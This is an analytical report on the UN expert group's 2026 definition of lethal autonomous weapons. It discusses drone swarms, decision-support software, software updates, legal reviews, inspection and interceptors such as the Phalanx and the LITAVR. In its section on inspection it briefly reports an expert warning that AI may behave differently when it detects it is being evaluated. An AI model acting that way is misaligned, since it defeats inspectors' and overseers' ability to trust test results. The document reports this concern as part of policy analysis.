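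This is evidence of how people talk about these weapons, but only weak evidence that the image affects what governments do. When delegates argued over paragraph 25 on 31 August 2026, their examples were missiles, torpedoes, mines, loitering munitions and air defences, and nobody mentioned a humanoid. There is no armed humanoid in the combat record either. The best evidence of weapons choosing their own targets is for small aircraft with explosives inside, such as the Harpy and the autonomous Molniya.

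The film robot is also misleading because it sees, decides and shoots by itself. In 2016 the scholar Heather Roff compiled a database of 284 weapons from five major exporting countries and coded each for about 20 capabilities. As Conn reports, most "smart" weapons scored well on moving by themselves and on finding targets, but few if any scored well on a third index, which covered planning, setting goals and communicating. Roff expected progress to come more from communications and target identification than from new hardware. Swarm software adds communication and planning to drones that may otherwise be ordinary.

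### How drones divide targets

The drones in a swarm need a shared list of targets. Each drone sends the others what its software has detected, typically a position, a type of object, a confidence score and a time. Suppose two drones each report a truck, the reported positions are 10 metres apart, and each position could be wrong by 15 metres. The software has to determine whether the reports describe one truck or two. If it wrongly merges them, a truck drops off the list, and if it wrongly keeps them separate, two drones may attack the same truck.

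The swarm then allocates the targets. Ten drones can divide ten vehicles, one each, in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software needs a shortcut. One common method is an auction, in which drones bid for targets according to distance, battery life or the chance of a hit. The bidding continues until the division is good enough for the group.

The best choice for a group of drones may differ from the best choice for a single drone. Suppose drone A is one kilometre from a truck and two from a tank, while drone B is two kilometres from the truck and five from the tank. Alone, A would attack the truck because it is closer. But B would then fly five kilometres to the tank, and the pair would cover a total of six. If A takes the tank and B takes the truck, they cover only four. A's target therefore depends on where B is, and an investigator who examined only A's camera footage might not understand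 why A chose the farther vehicle.

The swarm also has to reassign targets when it loses drones. If one stops sending messages, the others can put its target up for bidding again. But a jammer may only have blocked its radio, in which case the first drone and its replacement may both strike the same vehicle. Under heavy jamming, a swarm can break up into single drones that each follow the last plan they received.

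These exchanges distinguish a swarm from a mass launch. When one drone in a swarm detects something or is lost, another can change what it does. Ten drones whose pilots each mark a truck for their own drone are not a swarm, even if they all arrive together, and neither are 50 Shaheds that a crew sends to 50 sets of stored coordinates.

### What swarms have done in combat

In an early and widely reported American test in October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* described the drones as sharing a "hive-mind", but judged that the technology had not reached the stage of lethal autonomous weapons. The test provides good evidence of coordinated flight but little evidence about targeting.

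The best public figure for the use of swarms in combat comes from Euromaidan Press, which reports that Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred swarm missions by 2025 with software from the company Swarmer. The software lets a group of drones determine which one strikes first and adapt if one fails. This is real coordination because the drones both allocate tasks and reassign them. The article does not report how many drones flew on each mission, what they hit or who chose the targets.

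A hundred missions is a small number in this war. If we assume each used ten drones, the total would be about 1,000, or half a percent of what Ukraine used in an average month of 2025 by Molloy's count. Euromaidan Press reported that several Ukrainian companies were testing swarms but that deployment remained limited. Commanders have good reason to want more swarms, since one person struggles to operate more than five drones at once.

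The evidence for Russian swarms is weaker. The same article describes six AI-equipped Russian loitering drones flying together, each with a large onboard computer, a 4G modem and distinct wing markings, and suggests that they may have been testing swarm coordination. The article does not name the model, but the drones resemble accounts of the V2U. The markings could help the drones' cameras tell one another apart, but could equally help the ground crew, and the modems could carry messages between drones or send video to an operator. Showing that the six were a swarm would require intercepted messages between them, or an observation of one changing course because of what happened to another.

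The six or so Molniyas in the Zaporizhzhia attack were not transmitting, so they could not have shared detections by radio. They may have been built to choose their own targets, but they were probably not a swarm. Swarmer's drones, by contrast, coordinate but may attack only targets that people have chosen. A government regulating machines that select targets should therefore not use swarming as a proxy.

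### The dispute over "functionally integrated"

Suppose a scout drone finds a truck, selects it and sends its position to a second drone, which flies there and explodes. Together the drones carry out the whole attack without a person, but neither fits the opening text of paragraph 25 by itself, because the scout can't engage a target and the second drone can't identify or select one.

Few governments wanted to leave that loophole open. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at an earlier session warned that "integrated combination" could imply that all the functions must be in a single physical unit. Mexico defended the later phrase, "functionally integrated", because it ruled out that reading.

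In the United Nations transcript of the morning of 31 August, Russia distinguished attack elements from auxiliary elements, such as those for target selection or command and control, and it too said the text should cover both even when they are separate units. It proposed restoring "functionally integrated" before "combination", as in the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS. This position was broader than one might expect, because Russia's own definition of a LAWS excludes ordnance.

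The United States proposed the words "whose integrated functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage a target, because it wanted the definition to attribute these functions to the system rather than to its components. South Korea supported this wording, and Israel and India were willing to consider it. Israel itself proposed "their integral technological components", which would have tied the components more closely to the weapon.

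According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to a LAWS, and it was open to changes that would make this clearer.

Russia could accept the chair's replacement of "functionally integrated" with "operate together", and Britain preferred the new phrase because the old one had no understood definition. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was technically more precise and the new one perhaps broader. Bangladesh feared that "operate together" would create uncertainty about networked systems. It wanted the text to focus on the ability to identify, select and engage targets, whether a single platform or several connected components performed those functions. India asked to add "their" before "technological components" to link the components to the weapons.

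The adopted sentence omits India's word and the language Bangladesh wanted. It settles the question that most worried Russia and Mexico, because components can operate together without sharing an airframe. Israel and Australia had wanted to know how close the link to the weapon must be, and the sentence leaves that open.

### How loose a link is too loose

In his EJIL:Talk! post, Sari objects that the new wording may cover too much. He argues that "functionally integrated" limited the characterization to components that a weapon needed to operate. A missile battery needs its launcher. It may use data from a military weather station, but it can fire without them, so the station was not part of the system under the earlier wording. Sensors and software can "operate together" with a weapon much more loosely than a launcher, which engineers normally design to work with its missile.

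Sari is most concerned about networks in which one sensor records a possible target, a program somewhere else analyses the data, and whichever weapon is available attacks. An hour later, a different sensor and weapon might do those jobs. The combination that counts as an autonomous weapon would therefore keep changing, and it would sometimes be impossible to determine in advance. He adds that, because the definition's test is capability, a literal reading might cover individual sensors and programs just for being able to contribute to an attack.

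The grammar of the adopted sentence resolves part of this objection. In the chapeau, the singular verb in "that is capable of" refers to the combination, so the combination as a whole must be capable of the three functions. A radar can help identify a target but can't engage one, so it is not a LAWS by itself. This is close to what the United States wanted, and it makes Sari's broadest reading, in which a component is covered by the characterization merely because it might contribute, rather hard to defend.

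His other point is stronger, because the grammar does not determine which components belong to the combination. One possible test is to remove each component in turn and see whether the rest could still complete an attack. The weather station would fall outside the system, as Sari thinks it should. But suppose three radars cover the same valley and a weapon can use any of them. Applied strictly, the test would exclude all three, because the weapon can still attack after losing any one, even though it needs at least one to detect targets. Military networks have spare sensors so that they can keep working after such losses, which suggests that the old wording would also have been hard to apply to them.

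A better test might be whether the component supplied data that the weapon used to identify, select or engage a target in that attack. A radar that supplied the target's position would pass. A weather station would usually fail, but might pass if the weapon used its wind data to correct its aim. The answer would be clear after an attack, but a lawyer reviewing the weapon needs it beforehand.

That timing matters for the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Sari warns that states might have to review assets that are not weapons, because they might feed information to one. Paragraph 25 is not law and cannot create that duty by itself, but a government could still use it as a guide to what to review. A network with ten sensors, four analysis programs and five types of munition can combine one of each in 200 ways, and reviewers could hardly test them all. They could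 approve certain combinations and require the network to block the rest, which would also give commanders a fixed list of what the weapon system includes.

### Ten drones and an eleventh truck

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a column of ten army trucks, and an officer sends ten drones to attack them. The drones divide the trucks among themselves, so the officer does not know which drone will hit which truck. Paragraph 25 still excludes these drones, because people identified the formation and the officer determined it as a specific group of targets. The result is the same whether "the system" means one drone or all ten, since each drone can attack only a truck that the officer chose.

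If an eleventh truck joins the column, the answer stays the same as long as the drones can keep track of the original ten. But if their software recognizes only "army truck", it can't tell the new truck from the others. Ten drones that each pick a different truck at random will hit ten of the eleven, so the new truck has about a 91% chance of being hit. Even if only five drones survive the approach, the chance is still about 45%.

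A government could call that hit a malfunction, as it could with a single drone that switches trucks, but this would not be convincing if the crew knew that the software would attack any truck inside a box on the map. The officer would then have authorized attacks on a category of target, and the chair's explanation of 4 September, in the United Nations transcript, does not exclude a system on that basis. The newly arrived truck might also be civilian or carrying wounded soldiers, and the officer's check of the first ten would not protect it.

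Whether one assesses each drone or the whole swarm matters when the drones have different jobs or permissions. The answers in the table are inferences from the wording of the definitions, and assume that the drones could kill someone and that no person intervenes after launch.

| Mission | Each drone judged alone | Swarm judged as one system |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drones divide ten trucks that a person identified | No drone is a LAWS | Not a LAWS |
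| An eleventh truck arrives, but the drones keep to the original ten | No drone is a LAWS | Not a LAWS |
| Any drone may attack trucks that join the column | Every drone is a LAWS | LAWS |
| Only two reserve drones may attack trucks that join | Two drones are LAWS | LAWS |
| A scout selects any truck in the area, and the other drones only strike where it sends them | No drone is a LAWS | LAWS |

Paragraph 25 allows both approaches. The words "one or more weapons" can describe a swarm, but a single drone with its own camera and recognition software is also a combination of a weapon and technological components. The case in the last row is a good reason to assess the swarm as a whole. If each drone were assessed separately, an army could avoid the characterization by giving each function to a different machine.

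States could treat drones as one system when one drone's choice of target depends on another's data. Drones A and B would then form a single system, while ten drones with ten pilots would be ten systems. The rule becomes awkward if a whole brigade works from one digital map, because nearly every weapon's target would depend on shared data. States would probably have to limit the rule to data that pass between machines without a person approving the target.

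Whether the drone or the swarm counts as the weapon also affects any later limit on how long a LAWS may operate. If each drone can fly for only 40 minutes, a one-hour limit per drone has no effect, and an army could keep the swarm searching the same district all day by sending replacements. The limit would work only if it applied to the whole swarm, or if a person had to make a new decision before each replacement joined.

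### Mistakes that belong to the group

Sharing detections can make a swarm more or less accurate, depending on how it combines them. Suppose ten drones each have a 5% chance of mistaking a tractor for a military truck, and their errors are independent. If the swarm attacks when any drone reports a truck, the chance of a false alarm is about 40%. If only three drones look at the tractor and all three must agree, the chance falls to about one in 8,000. In practice the errors would rarely be independent, because the drones would probably run the same model and might see the tractor from similar angles. Requiring three drones to agree would therefore prevent far fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests.

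Testing one drone would reveal the 5% error rate but nothing about the rule for combining reports. INHR, an organization that runs expert talks on military AI, told the GGE on 31 August that developers should test agentic systems "as complete interacting systems" and look for behaviour that emerges from the interaction, according to the United Nations transcript. Agentic systems can perceive, decide and act on their own. Critics cited in *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* fear that interactions within or between swarms will make unpredictable events more likely and so escalate conflicts.

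The characterization does not mention swarms or collective behaviour. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a technical overview from the UN's own disarmament research institute, had appeared six years earlier, so the omission can hardly be because the subject was new. There is a reasonable case for leaving swarms out, because a definition has to identify the weapons, and rules on testing can then deal with how they behave. But those rules would need to state that developers must test the whole swarm, because the definition doesn't establish that a swarm counts as one unit.

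### Software that only advises

A decision-support system is the hardest part of a network to classify, because it may do most of the work of finding a target but never fires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) treats these systems as a separate category from autonomous weapons and compares the two by function, effect on the decision to use force, and the part of the targeting process they cover.

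The distinction is clear when an officer approves a target the software proposed and a crew attacks it, but it disappears if the software sends its top-ranked target straight to an armed drone. The software and the drone then identify, select and engage the target together, so the pair meets the chapeau, even though the same program only proposes targets in the first case.

Australia's understanding is difficult to apply to that pair. It referred to systems that provide information to a LAWS, which could include a program that supplies the target. If such programs were always outside the characterization, an army could move target selection from the drone to a computer on the ground and argue that the drone was only following coordinates. Australia probably meant something narrower, such as software that supplies maps or intelligence. In den Bosch did not mention decision support when he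 recorded the group's understandings on 4 September.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) warns that advisory software may not qualify as an autonomous weapon because people still oversee it, yet its use may lead to many more civilian deaths. The paper also warns that a focus on LAWS could cause lawyers and officials to overlook this software. Speed is one reason for concern. If a program proposes 200 targets a day and two officers review them in separate eight-hour shifts, they have less than five minutes for each target. Doubling the number of proposals halves that time, even though the officers' formal authority stays the same.

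Armed forces already use such software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists, among the AI systems in service, battlefield coordination platforms that help with real-time targeting. It argues that models for governing LAWS were not designed for the problems of modern AI, such as decisions that people can't easily interpret. In *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, a campaigner's account of the GGE's March session, Varella (2026) reports that the American military kept using Anthropic's AI model Claude in its war on Iran. She presents this as part of the use of AI for targeting but doesn't describe what the model did in any particular strike, so her account can't show how much the officers relied on it.

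These concerns are a good argument for rules on decision support, but a weaker one for including all decision support in paragraph 25. A program that only advises cannot engage a target, and a definition that didn't require this ability would cover much ordinary intelligence software. Separate rules could require enough time for review, a record of what the officer saw and checks on how often officers reject a proposal.

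A command network can become a LAWS without any change to its drones, because the exclusion sentence depends on what people do in each attack. Paragraph 25 excludes the network while an officer approves each target, but the exclusion stops applying once the army removes that step and lets the software pick any vehicle in an area.

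## Commercial parts, software and what a weapon is capable of

A single drone can also become a LAWS without any visible change, because its ability to search for targets may depend on one file in its computer. Under paragraph 25, classification depends on what a combination of parts "is capable of". That is fairly easy to establish for a missile, which leaves the factory as a finished product. A cheap drone has no such fixed form. The frame, motors and camera may come from civilian suppliers, the processor from a computer company and the targeting software from another firm. These parts become a weapon only when somebody, possibly a soldier, joins them to an explosive.

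An army can add guidance to its existing drones for a small fraction of what they cost. Velhan, citing Le Monde, puts the price of the TFL-1 module at $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. About 20 Ukrainian brigades were using it. The processors can also be ordinary products, such as the Nvidia minicomputer that Russia uses in its autonomous Molniya drones and, apparently, in weapons that have only terminal guidance.

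The same hardware can thus be part of a LAWS or a guided weapon. The Lieber Institute article on target selection calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. In a cheap drone, that capacity is mostly software. Conn (2025) warns in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that in complex systems it is hard to define when autonomous components turn a "human controlled" weapon into an autonomous one.

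### "Designed to" or "capable of"

The GGE could have defined these weapons by their purpose instead. India said on the morning of 31 August 2026 that "designed to" would be more appropriate, though this was not a red line, according to the United Nations transcript. It distinguished the phrase from the disputed words "primarily designed" in the protocol on incendiary weapons. Without "primarily", a weapon with several purposes could meet the definition if one of them was attacking targets by itself.

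China wanted the stricter version. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, it gave the example of a system whose main job is to mark targets or light up the battlefield, but which might in extreme circumstances hit and kill someone. China feared that a test of capability would cover such a system. That seems unlikely in most cases, because a flare that falls on a soldier by chance has not identified or selected that soldier.

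Mexico and Ireland opposed any test based on design, and Ireland called "designed to" another loophole. Switzerland said the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. The chair, In den Bosch, indicated that he did not admire the incendiary protocol either.

Commercial parts strengthen the Swiss objection, because a drone that soldiers assemble has several designers. One company may have designed the frame for filming, another may have designed the processor for factory robots, and someone else may have written the recognition software for traffic cameras. All of them could truthfully deny designing an autonomous weapon, and the soldiers who joined the parts might say they had designed nothing.

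However, a test of purpose would sometimes cover more than a test of capability. According to Velhan, the company that makes the TFL-1, The Fourth Law, says its goal is fully autonomous strike drones. If it sold a drone that was ready for a search function but did not yet have one, a lawyer could argue that the company had designed it to select targets, even though it could not yet do so.

That afternoon the chair proposed a compromise, components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage, which briefly left both tests possible. India liked it for that reason and thought it overcame the difference between "designed to" and "can". Pakistan wanted "can" restored because the characterization had always rested on what a system could do, and it did not want to lose "that anchor" by accident. The next morning, according to another United Nations transcript, Israel said the new phrase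 met several of its concerns about the scope of "functionally integrated", but it was still considering the wording.

The adopted words, "is capable of", and the chair's statement of 4 September settled the dispute against India and China. India had given up a point it did not regard as essential. China may have found the result harder to accept. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, it had told the group that it had made concessions and that some of its concerns still had no response.

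### Three drones with the same hardware

Suppose an army has three identical quadcopters, each with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge. They differ only in their software.

The first drone has a function that can search an area and attack what it finds, but the crew has switched it off. This drone meets the capability test because nobody has to add anything to it. If the pilot marks a truck by hand, the exclusion sentence takes the drone out of the characterization for that attack. But the exclusion can't apply to a drone in a warehouse, because nobody is choosing a target. A lawyer reviewing the drone, or an official deciding whether to license its export, would have only the opening sentence to go by, and the drone fits that sentence. Later rules on buying or transferring LAWS could therefore cover many more drones than rules on using them.

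This case is harder if the search function is locked. If only the manufacturer can unlock it, the drone is arguably not capable of searching while the crew has it, but if the defence ministry holds the key, the state can enable the function whenever it wants. The TFL-1 already has a related kind of lock. It works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian forces cannot use a captured module on their own drones.

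The second drone needs an update before it can search. In ordinary speech it is not yet capable of searching, just as someone who could learn French in a year is not yet capable of speaking it. The present tense in "is capable of" supports this reading. But the distinction becomes slight if the manufacturer has finished and tested the update and the army can install it on thousands of drones overnight. An army could then keep a large stock of drones that were not LAWS and convert them just before a war.

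The third drone has a processor that could run search software, but nobody has prepared any for it. Soldiers might find or write some. If that possibility were enough to make the drone count as capable, the test would cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a reasonably fast computer, including many that pilots steer by hand to the target. India's complaint that most of the components have more peaceful uses than military ones would then be very hard to answer, so the definition of capability has to exclude this drone.

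The most workable definition of a weapon's capabilities would include only what its holders can make it do without adding hardware or software. Software that the army has already tested and stored for a drone should count as part of that drone. Otherwise, an operator could carry the software on a memory card, and the drone would not count as a LAWS until the operator inserted the card.

The table applies this limit to the three drones and a converted civilian drone. It covers only the test in the opening sentence, before any exclusion.

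| Drone | "Is capable of" | "Designed to" |
|---|---|---|
| Search function installed but switched off | Meets the test | Meets the test |
| Search function planned, but the drone needs an update | Meets the test only once the army holds the update | Probably meets the test |
| Processor could run search software that nobody has prepared | Does not meet the test | Does not meet the test |
| Civilian drone to which soldiers have added search software and an explosive | Meets the test | Disputable, because the original maker had no such purpose |

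Paragraph 25 contains no such limit, and does not specify who must be able to use the function or how soon. The chair's recorded understandings cover design purpose and the manner of engagement, but not changes to software. He had a reason to keep the text short. On 31 August he had told delegates that "every word added is a possible bone of contention". A rule about updates would have needed many words, and would have obliged governments to discuss how quickly they could convert their drones, which few would want to do in public.

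### Who has to notice an update

If an update can turn a drone into a LAWS, someone has to check whether it has. Under the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, states are responsible for this and should review any modification to "existing LAWS" that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects.

The words "existing LAWS" left a gap. They covered an update that improves the recognition software of a searching munition, but not one that gives a search function to a drone with terminal guidance, because the drone was not a LAWS before the update. The second update is the more important change, but it is easier to miss, because the draft's general duty to review new LAWS would apply to it only after someone had recognized that the army was acquiring a LAWS.

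By 3 September the duty was in paragraph 38(b), and delegations still disagreed widely about it. The United States said it could not accept the subparagraph. Russia asked the group to delete a subparagraph of 38 as redundant, but the transcript does not show which one. Brazil called the point "absolutely central". The United Kingdom objected to the drafting because it suggested that states should check whether the modification itself complied with IHL. The legal question is whether an army can still use an altered drone lawfully, since a change to its image processing is neither lawful nor unlawful by itself. Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier suggested wording about substantial changes to the circumstances in which a LAWS can be used lawfully, which would have met the British objection fairly well. In den Bosch postponed the matter.

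The adopted report kept legal reviews in some form. The United Nations transcript shows that on 4 September Türkiye stated its understanding that each state would conduct "the legal reviews referred to in paragraph 37" according to its own obligations. The transcripts don't establish whether the clause on modifications survived the last night of talks, but the American refusal on 3 September makes it unlikely that it survived unchanged.

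States party to Additional Protocol I, including Russia and Ukraine, have a duty to review weapons whatever the GGE's report contains. Stop Killer Robots (2026) made this point in March, when it asked the group to turn the whole section on reviews and testing into binding rules. But Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon and does not specify when an altered weapon becomes a new one, a question that seldom arises for a rifle but can arise with every update to a drone.

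Legal reviews normally take place when an army develops or buys a weapon. UNODA (2026), in its notice of an event on a SIPRI report, lists them among the tasks of military procurement and adds that states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. Software used at the front can change even faster. If a drone unit received new software every three weeks and a full legal review took three months, four more versions would arrive before the review of the first was finished.

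Reviewers could approve a range of uses instead of a single version. They might clear a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a specified type of terrain for up to 20 minutes, and require a new review only when an update goes beyond those limits. Conn notes that some autonomous functions, such as path planning, are generally uncontroversial, while others, such as using facial recognition to identify human targets, are deeply controversial. An update that helps a drone avoid trees could be approved quickly, but a lawyer should first review any update that adds a type of target.

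Some updates change the software's error rate without changing any setting, so a unit would also need a quick test. To be 95% confident that the software mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, testers would have to run it on about 300 different pictures of such vehicles without error. A computer can do that in minutes, whereas flying 300 test attacks after every update would be infeasible. The result would hold only for vehicles and conditions like those in the pictures, and it would become less reliable if developers trained later versions on the same set.

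The drafts also dealt with weapons that change their own instructions. Under the December text, states should ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would prevent a drone from adding buses to its target list by itself, but it would not cover human errors such as a technician loading the wrong list.

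### What an inspector could see

An inspector could not tell the first two quadcopters apart by looking at them, because they have the same camera and processor and the search function is software. Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting launchers, but to check a limit on software they would have to examine the code on the computer.

Hardware occasionally provides a clue, as the missing antennas on the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia did, but investigators still needed the unencrypted software to work out what the drones were programmed to find. When a drone has an antenna, investigators can't tell from the hardware whether its crew used the link.

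Governments are unlikely to open their software to inspectors, as Türkiye's reservation about source code suggests. The December draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. For possible violations, it called for "internal mechanisms" of investigation, which means each state would investigate itself.

The most relevant proposal concerned traceability. Nottingham University told the group on 3 September that the term should mean recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Such a record could show whether a drone's pilot had marked the truck or its software had chosen it. Pakistan argued that there could be no accountability without traceability. Israel had serious concerns because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL, and it supported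 an American request to delete the whole subparagraph. The United States was also willing to work on the concepts, but expected that to take much more effort.

Recording would be difficult on a weapon that destroys itself. The drone would have to transmit its record before impact, and jamming may already have cut the link. A ground station could at least store which software and settings the crew loaded before launch. The army could then publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file even slightly. After a disputed strike, investigators could check whether the file they were given matched the published hash, without the army having to publish the software itself. This would expose later tampering, but it could not prove that the army had recorded every launch.

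Inspectors who test a sample drone can miss its search function, because the owner can remove it before they arrive and load it again after they leave. The expert group INHR warned the GGE on 31 August that AI may also behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. This is unlikely in a $100 module that follows trucks, but a more serious concern in software that plans whole missions.

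### Controlling the parts

If outsiders cannot check the finished weapon, governments might try to control its parts. Export controls usually restrict goods by technical performance or by destination. Controls on performance miss much of what a cheap drone needs, because recognizing a truck does not take an especially powerful processor. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their lists of military and dual-use goods, generally leaves out software in the public domain. Russia is a member and the arrangement works by consensus, so its members are unlikely to agree on limits aimed at Russian drones.

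Controls based on destination go further. From 2022, the United States and the European Union restricted sales of many ordinary electronic parts to Russia. They later drew up a common list with Britain and Japan of priority goods, including processors, that Russia needs for its weapons. In March 2024, the EU also began requiring exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries.

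The Nvidia computers in Russian wreckage are evidence that such parts still reach Russian weapons makers, though it is unclear how. The makers could have bought them through another country or used old stock. Small, cheap goods are hard to police. The Nemesis brigade's order of 100 TFL-1 modules, for example, would have cost between $5,000 and $10,000 at the reported price, which is very small by the standards of the arms trade. Software is even harder to police, because nobody has to carry it across a border.

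The GGE's text adds little to these controls. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in minimal numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had dropped this paragraph by 3 September. Germany, Ireland and Chile were among those that regretted its removal, and Germany said it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations. The paragraph would hardly have applied to cameras or processors anyway, because it concerned complete weapons.

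Its absence matters more to companies that sell finished drones. Under paragraph 25 the combination of parts must be capable of all three functions, so a firm that sells only a guidance module has not made a LAWS. Whoever joins the module to an armed drone may have made one, and in Ukraine that can be a workshop or a brigade. Later rules on manufacture would therefore have to define the manufacturer. They would also have to address companies that add a search function by update months after selling a drone, because under the capability test the update creates the LAWS.

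India wanted a paragraph on civilian technology restating the principle, adopted by the GGE in 2019, that the group's work should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology or access to them. In den Bosch replied that the principles remained valid but that drafting elements of an instrument was a different exercise. India also raised the risk of diversion, in which goods end up with someone other than the intended buyer, and said on 3 September that others, including Armenia, shared this concern. The two requests are in some tension, since the controls that prevent diversion also slow civilian trade.

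Russia proposed to restore another passage from 2019, under which states developing these weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups, but the chair postponed that as well. The passage is sensible, but it applies to states that build LAWS, and an armed group might never need to obtain one from a state. If the group loaded search software onto an armed civilian drone, the result could meet paragraph 25 as fully as an army's munition. IHL would bind the group if it were a party to an armed conflict, but no government would have reviewed the weapon, and perhaps none would have licensed any part of it.

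## Weapons aimed at machines, and the word lethal

Some of the most automated weapons in service shoot at missiles, rockets and drones with nobody on board. Paragraph 25 describes a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", so it isn't obvious that this description covers a weapon that targets only uncrewed machines.

### Guns, fragments and interceptor drones

The radar of a Phalanx gun searches for fast objects heading for its ship, and its computer works out which are threats. In automatic mode, the gun aims and fires without anyone's approval. It is useful only within about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. From 2005, the US Army used a land version to protect bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells.

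Crews of armoured vehicles have even less time, because a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres hits a tank in about half a second. Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, made its first combat interception in 2011. Its radar detects the grenade, its computer calculates whether the grenade will hit, and if so the system fires a burst of metal fragments at it. The crew can switch Trophy on or off, but nobody could react fast enough to approve a shot.

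Interceptor drones are slower and leave more for an operator to do. Ukraine wants them because a Patriot missile costs millions of dollars, while Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a single night in September 2025. That July, President Zelensky had set a target of producing up to 1,000 interceptors a day, but that figure doesn't show how many interceptors guide themselves.

The Ukrainian company F-Drones has supplied one such drone, the LITAVR, since autumn 2025, and the military uses it against Shaheds. According to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026), it costs 83,000 hryvnias (roughly $2,000), carries a 500-gram warhead and flies at up to 300 kilometres an hour. LITAVRs built since March 2026 have terminal guidance. The system highlights a target up to two kilometres away, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target visually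 and presses an "Intercept" button, and the drone then flies at it by itself. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the warhead. At full speed, a LITAVR chasing a Shahed that flies at 180 kilometres an hour needs about a minute to close a two-kilometre gap, which gives the operator some time to notice a mistake.

Later interceptors may leave the operator less to do. Brave1, Ukraine's state defence technology cluster, says that dozens of companies are working on terminal guidance for interceptors and that many of them see it as a step towards full autonomy. Automatic target detection is another Ukrainian priority for 2026. Large raids are a strong reason to automate further, because a force that needs a pilot for every interception can run out of pilots while it still has interceptors.

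As described, the LITAVR falls outside paragraph 25 whether or not it could kill anyone, because its operator chose the specific drone it attacks. A Phalanx in automatic mode is not excluded on that ground, because its crew has chosen only a class of incoming objects. The words about loss of life therefore matter for the Phalanx, Trophy and any future interceptor that picks its own targets.

### The argument over lethality

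The December 2025 rolling text of the CCW GGE on LAWS did not mention death in its description of what these systems do. The word "lethal" appeared in their name, and a subparagraph provided that a system could still be a LAWS if it was used non-lethally. On the morning of 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the group that this was not enough, arguing that lethality was an integral part of the mandate and that without it the definition would cover cases in which a weapon only damaged infrastructure. It proposed the words "causing death to a person".

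The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force", and India was willing to delete subparagraph (b) in return. South Korea offered both phrases that afternoon. It wanted to keep (b) and saw no contradiction in adding "lethal force" to the opening sentence.

France said in the morning that IHL contains no definition of lethality and that the group should not write one. Panama made a broader objection that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. IHL protects civilian objects, and it protects civilians from injury as well as death, so a test based on death alone would leave out much of the harm that the law forbids. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived.

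Panama was right about the law, since the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers covers a non-lethal injury. But a definition can use lethality to identify a group of weapons without implying that other harm is lawful. France evidently took this view, because later that afternoon it accepted "with lethal force" on the grounds that (b) still covered weapons used to wound people or destroy objects. India offered a similar reassurance by citing the GGE's 2018 report, which had recorded that the mandate's reference to lethality does not affect the rules on the conduct of hostilities.

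Norway objected that nobody could classify a weapon under Russia's wording until after it had fired. It added that engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill people. Pakistan likewise insisted that any mention of lethal force describe what the system can do, not the outcome of one attack.

Delegates also disagreed about what "lethal force" meant. The chair, In den Bosch, borrowed a definition from criminal law: force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. That is broader than the adopted phrase, which mentions only loss of life. Brazil proposed "physical force" instead, to leave out systems with no physical effects, and Switzerland proposed "force". The United States was open to the Swiss wording, and In den Bosch ended the day with "with force" as one of his two options. That wording would have covered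 the Phalanx and Trophy regardless of whether they might kill anyone.

### Whose death counts

The test in the opening sentence is whether a weapon could kill, as In den Bosch explained on 4 September, and under (b) the weapon remains a LAWS even when a particular attack kills nobody. The weapon that took a limb from Panama's civilian would therefore be covered if it could have killed that person.

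Subparagraph (b) does not cover weapons that cannot kill. On 31 August, Senegal asked whether the group should exclude autonomous systems solely because they lack lethal force, and In den Bosch answered that (b) included them. But his formal statement, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, covers only systems "with the mentioned capability". A drone that catches other drones in a net, or a laser that can only damage a camera, would normally fall outside the characterization even if it chose its targets autonomously.

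An interceptor with an explosive warhead is harder to classify, because the adopted phrase does not specify whose life. An interceptor that can select and attack a helicopter can kill the pilot, so it meets the test. Even a system meant for uncrewed targets can attack a crewed aircraft by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. Ukraine has also sent light propeller planes with gunners aboard to hunt Russian drones. These planes can fly about as fast as a Shahed, so an interceptor could not rely on speed to tell them apart.

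Bystanders are at risk as well. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of another American ship and killed an officer. An interceptor's warhead or falling debris could also kill someone on the street.

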